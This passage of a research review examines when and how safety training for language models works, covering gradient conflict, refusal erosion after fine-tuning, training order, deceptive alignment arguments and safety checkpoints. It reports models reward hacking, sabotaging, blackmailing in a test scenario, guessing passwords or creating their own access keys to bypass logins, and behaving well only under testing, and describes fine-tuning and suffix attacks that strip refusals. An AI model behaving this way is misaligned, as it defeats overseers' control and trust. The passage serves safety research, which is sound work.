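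Safety training sometimes does little harm to capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safety training even made agents more useful at completing tasks within the limits of their permissions. Under restricted permissions, the original model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts, compared with 25.0% after training on the task alone and 91.7% after safety training. With broader permissions, the safety-trained agents also got more done than the original model.

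These tasks always had a solution within the limits, so an agent could respect them and still finish. Safety training may well reduce capability more when the safe response is to do nothing.

### Removing the overlap from safety updates

If safety training damages capabilities because the updates overlap, developers could remove the overlap from each safety update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this with orthogonal projection. They compute gradients on two small sets of general examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They then subtract any component along those directions from each safety gradient.

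PCGrad, the gradient surgery method, removes only the part of a gradient that conflicts with another gradient. With the earlier gradients, (3, 0) for a capability and (−1, 1) for safety, PCGrad and orthogonal projection both change the safety gradient to (0, 1). If the safety gradient is (1, 1), PCGrad leaves it alone, but orthogonal projection still changes it to (0, 1). Orthogonal projection therefore removes overlap that would have improved the capability as well as overlap that would have harmed it.

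A small step in the remaining direction leaves the losses on the general examples about the same. This protects only the capabilities that those examples represent, and only while the gradients are up to date, so the researchers recompute them every few updates. When they computed the gradients only at the start, accuracy on factual questions fell as much as it did without the method.

In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 safety examples, first by supervised fine-tuning and then on pairs of answers. They also tried adding 10,000 general examples. Higher scores are better on every test:

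| Test | Before | Safety data only | With projection | With general data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: StrongReject | 44.8% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 73.2% |
| Safety: WildChat | 16.0% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 35.2% |
| Following instructions | 64.3% | 51.9% | 64.0% | 56.9% |
| Short factual questions | 3.3% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| General knowledge | 73.5% | 72.1% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

The projection almost eliminated the loss in instruction following and hardly affected safety, but general knowledge fell slightly more with the projection than without it. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the projection raised the instruction-following score from 43.3% to only 57.7%, still well below the original 67.3%, and lowered the WildChat safety score from 59.4% to 45.8%.

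Sun and colleagues summarize the Qwen results as an increase in average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%. These figures average the relative changes on ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate them. About 86% of the increase comes from the factual questions, where the share of correct answers rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, so the results for individual tests are more informative.

The last column of the table shows joint training, and here general data seems to have crowded out safety. The effect was even stronger on Llama 3.1, where supervised fine-tuning on safety data alone raised the WildChat safety score from 15.8% to 50.0%, but with general data added, the score ended at 14.4%.

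The small share of safety data, rather than a conflict between safety and capability training, may explain the loss of safety. In the researchers' comparison of training time and data, adding general data increased the text from 4.0 million to 25.2 million tokens, so only about 16% of it was safety data. If each token counted equally, giving safety data more weight might have prevented much of the loss. Training was also faster with the projection (2 hours and 56 minutes) than with the extra data (4 hours and 5 minutes), though safety data alone took 1 hour and 49 minutes.

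*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) uses a projection in joint RL on safety and reasoning. It defines the safety tax of one update by comparing it with an update on reasoning alone, so the tax measures crowding-out over a single step. For small steps, the tax is positive only when the two gradients conflict, so the method changes the safety gradient only in that case. The projection also weakens the safety signal. It shortens the gradient (−1, 1) from the example above by 29%, and it would shorten a gradient more if the conflict were stronger. To limit this weakening, the method favors reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

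*SAVeR²* reports better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But the method also includes new safety rewards, a warm-up stage and training data chosen for its difficulty, so we can't tell from the overall result how much the projection contributed.

Another approach is to give safety its own directions inside each layer. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) explains why this could work. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, and safety training adds a second table to it. If the second table responds only to input directions that the first doesn't, the layer's old output stays the same. The more the two tables respond to the same directions, the more each alters the other's results. This argument covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the behaviors stay separate in the whole network.

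### How later training erodes refusals

When customers fine-tune a model on their own data, it can lose its safety behavior. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) measured the cosine similarity between the gradient for a customer's task and the gradient for a small set of safety examples, where a negative value means the two conflict. The cosine was 0.02 when the customer's data was clean, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. The conflict probably grew because harmful examples teach the model to comply with requests that the safety examples teach it to refuse.

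SafeGrad, their defense, projects the customer's gradient whenever it conflicts with safety. They tested it on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that was learning to classify the sentiment of short texts:

| Method | Attack success, 5% harmful data | Attack success, 25% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% |

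Average accuracy on the customer's task was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, so the protection cost very little.

The measured conflict seems too weak to explain such large differences. If the two gradients are weighted equally and have a cosine of −0.05, a small update makes safety worse only when the customer's gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. This can happen if the model already refuses confidently, because its safety gradient is then tiny. Noise may also have pulled the measured cosines toward zero, hiding a stronger conflict.

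It is unclear how much of SafeGrad's success comes from the projection. The method also trains the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, which gives it more information than a sample refusal does. When an ordinary safety loss replaced this one, the attack success rate with 20% harmful data rose from 4.4% to 11.7%. Each SafeGrad update also gives safety as much weight as the customer's task, whereas safety made up only about 9% of the data when Yi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into 1,000 of the customer's. They didn't compare SafeGrad with an equally weighted sum without the projection, which would have isolated the projection's effect.

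Even training on clean data may conflict with safety more often than SafeGrad's cosine of 0.02 suggests. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used a different safety loss on the same sentiment dataset and found opposing gradients in a large fraction of training steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model much easier to attack. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rates for two versions with extra safety training rose from 0% to 85.7% and 59.6%.

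To find out whether conflict was responsible, they used two existing methods to select the 100 least conflicting examples:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Random examples | Least conflicting, method A | Least conflicting, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

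Choosing the least conflicting examples reduced the attack success rate in five of six cases, but never brought it below 52%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it. Their test is somewhat indirect, because method A measures how closely an example's gradient resembles the gradient of harmful data, not whether it opposes a safety gradient. The angles between gradients can also change during training, so examples that seemed compatible at the start may conflict later.

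Gradient conflict can help explain why harmful data is more dangerous than clean data and why some clean examples do more damage than others, but not why ordinary examples with little measured conflict do so much damage.

The size of the change to the network is probably a large part of the answer. Fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama 3.1's general knowledge scores by 14 to 16 points, so the updates were much larger than the small steps for which a dot product is reliable. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, attack success was 2.4% to 24.5% after training on 100 examples, but 31% to 59% after training on 5,000. Yi and colleagues also used LoRA, which may be one reason clean data seemed less harmful in their experiments.

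Large updates alone don't explain why safety suffers more than other abilities. In Qwen2.5, general knowledge scores fell by only 3 to 5 points, while attack success rose to between 64% and 72%. Guo and colleagues argue that refusing depends on a fragile connection in the last layers that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. After fine-tuning, their measure of the refusal loss's curvature had increased 11-fold in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a science task. But they computed this measure from the gradients of refusals, which grow automatically once a model stops refusing, so the increase could be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

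There is better evidence that the model still recognizes harmful requests. Decoding the activity of intermediate layers showed that words of refusal still became more likely toward the end of the network, but words of compliance became even more likely. Making the model begin its answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% without retraining. Some of that drop may occur simply because a refusal naturally follows an apology.

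Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples. As in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the model may still be capable of much of the safe behavior it seems to have forgotten.

### Is refusal an exception to a rule?

A chatbot helps with almost every request, so we can think of refusing as an exception to a general rule of helping. What Rubruck and colleagues found about rules and exceptions might then apply to safety. This is an inference, since they studied small networks that sorted drawings of bugs.

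In their networks, learning the rule first pushed accuracy on the exceptions below chance. Similarly, the reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained only on helpfulness preferred the refusal of a dangerous request in just 0.2% of pairs. Guessing would have given 50%, so these models were applying the rule of helping where it gave the wrong answer. The mixed models, which trained on both kinds of data, were still below chance on these requests, at 41.6%.

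The bug networks also temporarily got worse at the rule when exceptions became more common in training. By analogy, a lot of safety data should make a model refuse too many harmless requests. The harmlessness specialists are an extreme example, as they almost never preferred to answer a harmless request that sounded alarming. If the analogy holds, more training on a realistic mixture should fix much of this over-refusal while the model continues to refuse harmful requests.

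The bug networks are less useful for predicting how quickly refusals recover. They relearned the exceptions slowly because their hidden layer had come to represent little besides the feature the rule used. A pretrained language model already represents much of what makes a request harmful, and Guo and colleagues found that signs of this representation survive fine-tuning. Harmful requests also have more in common with each other than odd bugs do. A language model could therefore learn refusal as a second general rule, which should be easier to restore than a list of exceptions.

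## Should safety behavior be trained early, late or throughout?

The best time for safety training depends on how a model will generate its answers and what training comes afterward. Starting partway through pretraining often made a small language model safest, but one cautious way of generating answers usually worked best when safety data was included from the start. Later training on other tasks can also erase safety behavior, which is a reason to include safety data throughout.

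### A delayed start in pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter language models on 600 billion tokens of web pages, math and code. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

The safety data consisted of harmful web pages that another language model had rewritten to keep the facts but explain the dangers. The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text, so that the model being trained learned to expect the tag near harmful content.

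The models saw only text rated as safe until the safety data started, so a late start meant a period without harmful topics, followed by one in which those topics came with warnings and refusals. The results may not apply to a developer who pretrains on unfiltered text and adds safety data later, because that model would learn from harmful text first and need correcting afterward.

Each model generated answers in two ways. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten likeliest. SafeBeam, a safety-aware method, develops ten candidate answers in parallel and keeps discarding those that the warning tag is most likely to follow. The table shows which starting points made the models safest:

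| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Right after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on math problems | 20% | 0% |
| Against automated attacks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The automated attacks add a string of characters to a harmful request and adjust the string until the model complies. SafeBeam resisted them best when safety training started later, so starting at the beginning isn't always best, even with safety-aware decoding.

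With ordinary decoding, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the models right after pretraining. Removing harmful material evidently didn't teach it to decline harmful requests.

Sam and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could tell safe from harmful text using only the activity in a model's last layer. The separation was cleanest when training included safety data and tags from the start. This probably helps SafeBeam, which relies on the model assigning the tag a high probability in the right places. But the model with the cleanest separation was not the safest under ordinary decoding. Guo and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuned chat models can recognize a harmful request and still comply with it.

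Early safety data did not seem to crowd out capabilities:

| Safety data starts after | Average of seven tests | Trivia questions | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Trivia questions account for most of the gap between the first and last rows, possibly because the rewritten pages preserved facts that filtering removed. Models that started safety training early were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary decoding, so this experiment shows no loss of usefulness from early safety training.

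### Timing or amount?

An earlier start also means more safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the mixture with safety data for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues reply that models with more safety data were not consistently safer. If only the amount mattered and more were always better, the 0% start would have been safest on every test.

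This reply doesn't rule out that a moderate amount of safety data might be best no matter when it appears. Starts at 20% and 60% would then do best because they supply a moderate amount. Researchers could isolate timing by giving every model the same safety examples and varying only when they appear.

The differences could also be partly due to chance. For ordinary decoding, the researchers sampled each model's answers five times, which measures how much one model's answers vary but not how much the results would change if the model were pretrained again.

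They suggest a delay helps because early safety data may compete with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules. A later start would let the model connect safety to concepts it already has. This would resemble gradient starvation, with the shallow rules as the shortcut. But they didn't test this explanation, and the capability scores show no sign that early safety data slowed basic learning.

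### Conflicting tasks at different times

Learning two conflicting behaviors at different times can make it easier to change one without disturbing the other. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained small two-layer transformers on two copying tasks. Each sequence contained four strings of five symbols, each followed by its first or last symbol, and then a fifth string without an answer. The network had to infer from the examples which symbol to copy.

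One group of networks had balanced training, with equal shares of the two tasks throughout. The other had staggered training, which the researchers call "imbalanced". The last-symbol task made up 90% of this group's training sequences at first, and its share gradually fell to 50%.

All 100 staggered networks learned to solve new sequences of both kinds, but only 22 of the 100 balanced networks reached 90% accuracy. Most of the others kept improving on the 20,000 training sequences but stayed near 50% on new ones, about what a network would get by randomly choosing whether to copy the first or last symbol. They had apparently memorized the training set.

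The researchers then trained the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks. They replaced its answers with a refusal symbol and included the other task in 10% of the sequences so that the networks wouldn't forget it. The staggered networks learned to refuse the chosen task and rarely refused the other. The balanced networks also refused many sequences of the other task, especially early in refusal training. The result was the same whichever task the networks learned to refuse.

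To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the attention part of the second layer by replacing its output with an average. Accuracy before refusal training then fell to:

| Pretraining | First-symbol task | Last-symbol task |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Staggered | 2.1% | 99.1% |

The balanced networks needed this component for both tasks. The staggered networks needed it only for the first-symbol task and solved the other mainly with a different part of the same layer. Refusal training then reused the components the networks already used for the tasks. If two tasks share a component, changing it so that the network refuses one task is likely to affect the other.

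The degree of separation between circuits also predicted over-refusal across many training settings, including a few where balanced training happened to produce separate circuits. This suggests that over-refusal depends on the separation itself, and that staggering is one way to separate the circuits.

The copying experiment has its own confound. If the last-symbol task's share falls steadily from 90% to 50%, it averages 70%, so the staggered networks got more practice on that task and less on the other. A second experiment came closer to giving both groups the same mix of data overall. The networks learned to write short profiles of people under rules such as "anyone named Bob must be a builder". The share of profiles that broke the rules stayed at 40% for one group and rose from 5% to 80% for the other, so the totals were about the same. Both groups then trained only on profiles that followed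 the rules.

After this final training, both groups of networks almost never broke a rule when they generated text freely. But when a prompt triggered a specific rule, such as a sentence about Bob that stopped just before his job, the staggered networks gave rule-breaking answers a lower probability than the other group did. This was true even though most of the profiles in their late pretraining data broke the rules. A safety test based only on freely generated text would have missed the difference.

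The copying experiment staggered two tasks without training on them one after another. Both were present from the start and had equal shares at the end, which protected the early one from being forgotten. Either task could go first, so the results don't favor putting safety first. Chatbot developers already stagger some behaviors by teaching language long before refusals. They could also stagger two behaviors within the same stage, for example by gradually raising the share of one. But Bruijns and colleagues note that it's unclear how far the effect extends to large models, which learn many tasks at once.

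### What happens when capability training comes last

When developers fine-tune a model on one task after another, safety tends to suffer more than capabilities do from being trained first. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on pairs of tasks in both orders. Each pair combined one of three capability tasks, such as grade-school science questions, with one of three safety tasks, and every task had 2,261 examples.

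The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the first task lost when the second followed, averaged over the three capability tasks:

| Safety task | Safety loss when capability training followed | Capability loss when safety training followed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a statement is toxic | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| Answering questions without social bias | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Responding well when told that a remark was unsafe | 2.8 | −0.2 |

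Performance fell more on the safety task than on the capability task in all nine pairs. In the toxicity task, the model's judgments of statements about Muslims worsened more than those about any other group, whichever capability task it was trained on next.

Some of the asymmetry arises because safety scores started further above the level of guessing. In one pair, toxicity training lowered accuracy on yes-or-no commonsense questions from 61.1% to 51.8%. In the reverse order, accuracy on toxicity fell from 91.2% to 53.1%. Guessing gives about 50% on either task, so both lost most of their advantage over guessing. The difference is clearer in other pairs. Training on bias questions lowered the science score by only 1 point, while training on science questions lowered the bias score by 43 points.

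Ung and colleagues suggest that safety training leaves the network where its loss is more sharply curved. At the end of training on a task, the gradient is close to zero, so a small movement of the parameters in one direction raises the loss by approximately

½ × curvature × distance²

If later training moves the parameters by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 when the curvature is 2 and by 0.1 when it is 20. Training on two of the three safety tasks ended at points with higher curvature than the capability tasks. The third, responding to criticism, had lower curvature, and the model forgot less of it. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in forgetting, but with only six tasks, this is weak evidence that safety behavior in general is easily forgotten because of high curvature.

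These safety tasks mostly tested whether the model could judge statements or answer questions fairly, and none tested refusals. Guo and colleagues later showed that models also lose refusals easily, but that ten safety examples can restore them. A small amount of safety training at the end may therefore repair much of the damage.

Putting safety last can still damage capabilities, as it did in the reasoning model that Huang and colleagues trained on short refusals. The model in the 2024 experiments answered in a few words, so it had no long chains of thought for safety training to damage. A developer also can't control which training comes last if customers fine-tune the finished model. Safety behavior that survives later training is therefore more valuable, and the math fine-tuning results from Sam and colleagues suggest that pretraining can help produce it.

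Behaviors can also pass from the end of one model's training to an early stage of another's. In supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a model on answers written by an existing model, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined traits that Google's Gemini picks up at this stage, including blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Filtering out training answers with undesirable properties worked surprisingly poorly. Dropping some small sets of prompts didn't remove the blackmail, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did.

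Good behaviors may spread the same way. Engels and Nanda suggest that a behavior becomes easier to transfer to later models once developers have trained it into a teacher model, perhaps by RL. One model's late safety training could then serve as early safety training for its successor.

### Safety data throughout reinforcement learning

OpenAI has tested whether a small, steady share of safety data can improve behavior during RL without harming capabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of compute, one on a standard mix of RL tasks and the other on a mix in which 5% of the data rewarded beneficial traits.

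The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They had a language model invent realistic conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good response. In one example, a manager wants to update the software on 620 working robots just to make their lights brighter for a visit. A good response would be to try a safer option first, or to update only a few robots and prepare a way to undo the change.

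| Measure | Standard RL | With 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations that test the traits (score from 0 to 1) | 0.406 | 0.607 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Software engineering tasks | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Refusals on alignment tests | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| Refusals in everyday conversations | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The model with trait data also did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice that the researchers had not built from the training data. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Scores fell by a statistically significant amount on three tests. On the 16 tests that drew on real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was 3.6 points, so the overall average may overstate the benefit for ordinary users.

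More frequent refusals explain only part of the improvement. In cases where neither model refused, the model with trait data still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Rewards in one domain also changed behavior in others. When all the trait data came from health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests, most of them unrelated to health. On one test, which uses coding tasks that a model can only pass by cheating, the model's score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained on the full set of trait conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of the traits, did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

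Trait training also made the model harder to steer toward harmful behavior. An instruction to play a bad medical adviser lowered the standard model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally.

In a further test, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give harmful medical advice. The score of the model with trait data fell by 0.08 on a general measure of misalignment, compared with 0.36 for the baseline. But the baseline hadn't been through RL, and they acknowledge that RL of any kind might make a model's existing behavior harder to change.

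These experiments support including safety data in RL, but they don't show that it is needed throughout. Each model was trained with trait data for the whole run or not at all. A run with the same data concentrated in the last tenth might have done as well, or better.

There are theoretical reasons to train safety behavior from the start and to continue throughout. Early trait training could give the intended motive a lead, which RL would then widen if it favors whichever motive is already stronger, as in Geodesic's toy model. Continuing the training could prevent the kind of loss that occurred in the Alice and Bob experiment by covering situations that the other RL tasks leave out.

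An experiment on reward hacking also supports training on safety alongside capabilities. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes the experiment, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in real coding environments. The models' misalignment spread well beyond reward hacking, to the point of sabotage. Varied safety training with human feedback was one of three remedies that worked. The others were preventing the reward hacking and changing the training prompts so that hacking didn't generalize.

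The benefits of trait training may depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) attempted an open replication because OpenAI had not released its training data or environments. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for 100 updates. The model improved on traits in domains it hadn't trained on and on other alignment tests, and it better resisted instructions to play a harmful character.

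The results were much weaker on other models, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, or that newer models had less room for improvement. Better data would solve the first problem, but more training of this kind would add little if newer models already have most of these traits.

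### Could the order of learning produce deception?

The order of learning might also affect whether a model adopts the aims its developers intend. If a model acquires some other aim and then comes to understand that training would change that aim, it might behave well just to protect it. This is called deceptive alignment. Behavior in training can't distinguish such a model from one that really shares the developers' aims.

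Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. The argument about order applies when training has high path dependence, which means that early events determine what kind of model comes out at the end. It goes roughly like this:

1. Early in training, the model learns a proxy, an aim that usually earns reward but differs from the intended one. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right edge of the level learned to run to the right.
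2. Harder and more varied training teaches the model what its developers want and how training works, but this knowledge doesn't yet control what it aims for.
3. Training can now raise the reward by giving the model the intended aim, by making it aim for whatever the developers want, or by extending its proxy into the future. In the last case, the model has a reason to do well in training so that it can pursue the proxy later.
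4. Extending the proxy may be the easiest change. Once the model behaves well for this reason, training has little left to correct.

As in gradient starvation, a model that already gives the right answers for the wrong reason gets little signal to learn the right one.

If path dependence is low, training ends at much the same solution whatever the model learned first. Deception is still possible, but whether it arises depends on which solution is simplest, and changing the order of training would do little to prevent it. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but took both possibilities seriously. Copies of BERT, an older language model, sometimes generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, which suggests that the path matters. But networks trained on arithmetic for a very long time can all arrive at the same exact method, however messy their early learning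 was.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two ways a model could start to scheme. It might form an ambitious aim independently of its role in training, then realize that doing well in training would help it achieve that aim. Or it might already understand training while its aims are still imperfect, and training might turn them into the nearest aim that earns full reward. If many aims would give a model a reason to do well in training, one of them may be closer to the model's current aims than the intended aim is.

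Good early training would help in the first case by leaving the model no harmful aim to protect. In the second, it would help only if the model's aims were nearly right by the time it understood its situation. Carlsmith also questions whether a model could protect its aims by scheming. If training keeps changing those aims even when the model behaves perfectly, the model would have less reason to scheme.

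Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that language models learn in a safer order, because pretraining teaches them what it means to follow instructions and behave ethically before they have long-term goals. When developers then reward a model for following instructions, the closest goal available to it is already roughly the one they intended.

If such a model makes a mistake because its understanding of ethics is slightly wrong, correcting that understanding immediately increases its reward. To become deceptive, the model would need a separate, more accurate idea of what its developers want and a reason to follow it only for now. A small step toward developing both would not increase reward, so gradient descent would not push the model in that direction. On this view, the intended aims are likely to form before the model has any other long-term aim to protect.

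Critics of this argument point out that understanding an aim isn't the same as having it. A model could predict perfectly what its developers would approve of without that knowledge determining its choices. The rewards may also be flawed. If human raters prefer a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth, a model that understands this could learn to please them. Its aim would then be wrong, though this wouldn't necessarily be deceptive alignment, since the model may have no hidden long-term plan.

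The experiments on training order provide some indirect evidence. Bruijns and colleagues' results favor path dependence, at least in small networks. Changing when the tasks appeared changed the circuits the networks built and how later training went. Even with identical balanced training, some networks learned the general method and others didn't. But these networks copied symbols and wrote profiles, and nothing in the experiments required them to understand their own training.

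It is also uncertain whether early aims would last. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that later RL checkpoints of o3 sided more with their grader. This suggests that aims can keep shifting late in training, though vigji saw no such shift in Olmo 3. The harmful fine-tuning test at OpenAI suggests that aims can persist, since the model's good behavior partly survived an attempt to change it. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that training could also entrench undesirable traits.

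During pretraining, a model may learn about its training and its intended aims at about the same time, while Wheaton's argument requires the two to be more separate. Public text used in pretraining now describes how companies train chatbots. Anthropic's synthetic documents about how Claude should behave are meant to instill good aims early, but any document that explains Claude's intended character is also evidence that someone is trying to shape it.

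A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same documents about its training and the same examples of the intended behavior, but in opposite orders, and then compare how the copies behave when they appear to be unobserved. None of the experiments described here did this, so the claim that the order affects deception is still supported mainly by argument.

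## At which points in training should safety be checked?

Developers should test safety at five points: before RL begins, during its first updates, when the model gains an ability that a harmful behavior requires, after the last stage of capability training, and on the finished model. A different mechanism can change the model's behavior at each point. The final test matters most because people will use that model. But that test can't show when a problem arose, and a model that recognizes tests may behave well only during testing.

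### Before reinforcement learning begins

RL mostly strengthens what a model already does, so a behavior's starting probability affects how common it becomes. Developers can measure this probability before the first update by having the model attempt a sample of the RL tasks. If it cheats on 5% of them, for example, RL can make cheating more frequent.

Some of these tendencies may come from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* points out that pretraining data includes a lot of text about AI, from fiction to research on scheming and reward hacking, and that models may pick up behavioral tendencies from it.

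A trait can already be common when RL starts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share parameters but have different safeguards, reports that in most long coding episodes at the start of RL, the model reasoned about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The rate rose little afterward, so an evaluator who looked only for growth during RL would have found almost none.

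Developers can also check the RL tasks for flaws that reward cheating. Anthropic uses models to search new tasks for such flaws, but they missed several that Mythos 5.1 later exploited. The company had used older, less capable models and had not rechecked old tasks after improving its methods. It has since found that weaker models catch more flaws when given much more computing time and better instructions.

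Tests at this stage miss behaviors that are too rare to appear in the sample and behaviors the model can't yet carry out.

### During the first updates

Some unrewarded traits settle within a few updates, as they did in Soubki and colleagues' math experiment. A developer who first tests at update 100 may miss the change and see only its result. Testing earlier, for example after 1, 3, 10 and 30 updates, would show which traits the reward favors while there is still time to fix the tasks.

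Anthropic researchers found a safety problem relatively early in Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning run by reading training episodes. Some computer tasks opened with a login screen but gave the model no password. The reward favored attempts in which the model guessed common passwords, such as "admin123", or created new access keys for itself.

They then built a test from tasks without this flaw. Every Claude model they tested looked for a way past the login screen in every attempt, so the habit was not new. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious hacks in about 20% of attempts. A full audit showed that around half of the computer-use tasks rewarded hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic withdrew those tasks from future runs until it could improve them.

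Early tests can give false reassurance about behaviors that spread slowly. In Geodesic's toy model, the hack became rarer at first and took over only much later. Averaging over long periods can also hide early changes. Each point on Anthropic's chart of grader awareness covers a sixth of the RL run, so the chart could not show a rise within the first few updates.

### When a harmful behavior becomes possible

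Some harmful behaviors require an ability that the model has to learn first, as sabotaging software requires knowing how to write it. Developers could therefore schedule a safety test for when the model first passes an absolute threshold on that ability.

The average loss is a poor guide to when a model learns a particular ability. If the ability matters for one token in 1,000 and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 4 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.003, which is easy to miss on a learning curve.

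Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden improvements that the total loss conceals. Their method, POLCA, follows each training example separately and splits the change in its loss among different directions in parameter space. For a direction b and an example with gradient g, the contribution of a small parameter movement d is approximately

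(b · g) × (b · d)

plus a correction for curvature. For example, suppose an example's gradient is (3, −1) and the parameters move by (−0.01, −0.02). Movement along the first axis lowers the loss by 0.03, and movement along the second raises it by 0.02. The total loss falls by just 0.01, so it hides most of the progress along the first axis.

POLCA then groups examples whose losses fall at similar times along the same direction, assuming they depend on the same skill. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. These digits made up at most about 51% of any group when they grouped digits by ordinary loss curves, but 97% of one group when they used POLCA.

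The average loss leveled off around step 1,000. Learning accelerated most sharply after that point in about 36% of POLCA's groups, but in none of the groups from ordinary loss curves. The researchers call these late accelerations hidden breakthroughs. Every curve has a point of sharpest acceleration, so this count shows that learning continued after the average loss leveled off, not that each change was abrupt. The individual curves are better evidence of abruptness. In a model trained on Wikipedia, several groups that corresponded to grammatical constructions improved suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly.

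The larger of the two models had only 40 million parameters. POLCA also needs frequent measurements. The researchers took them every 20 steps in the addition experiment, and they expect the method to work less well with the sparser checkpoints of large models. For now, developers would do better to test for the particular abilities they worry about.

### Gaps between checkpoints

Widely spaced checkpoints can hide the order in which behaviors appear. Suppose a model learns to write working malware at update 1,200 and to refuse requests for it at update 1,800. If the developer tests every 1,000 updates, both behaviors first show up at update 2,000. The developer can't tell from these results that for 600 updates the model could write malware and had not yet learned to refuse.

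Testing shows which of two events came first only if a test falls between them. If tests run every 1,000 updates and their timing relative to the events is random, the chance of this is 60% for events 600 updates apart and 20% for events 200 updates apart. Tests could also miss a temporary loss of refusals that begins and ends between them.

Developers can reduce this problem by saving more checkpoints than they test. If a behavior changed between two tests and they saved 63 checkpoints in between, they can test the middle one, then keep testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. Six tests are enough to locate a single lasting change. This requires more storage, about a terabyte per checkpoint for a model the size of Beam. The search starts only when two tests give different results, so it would still miss a change that reversed between them.

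### Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning

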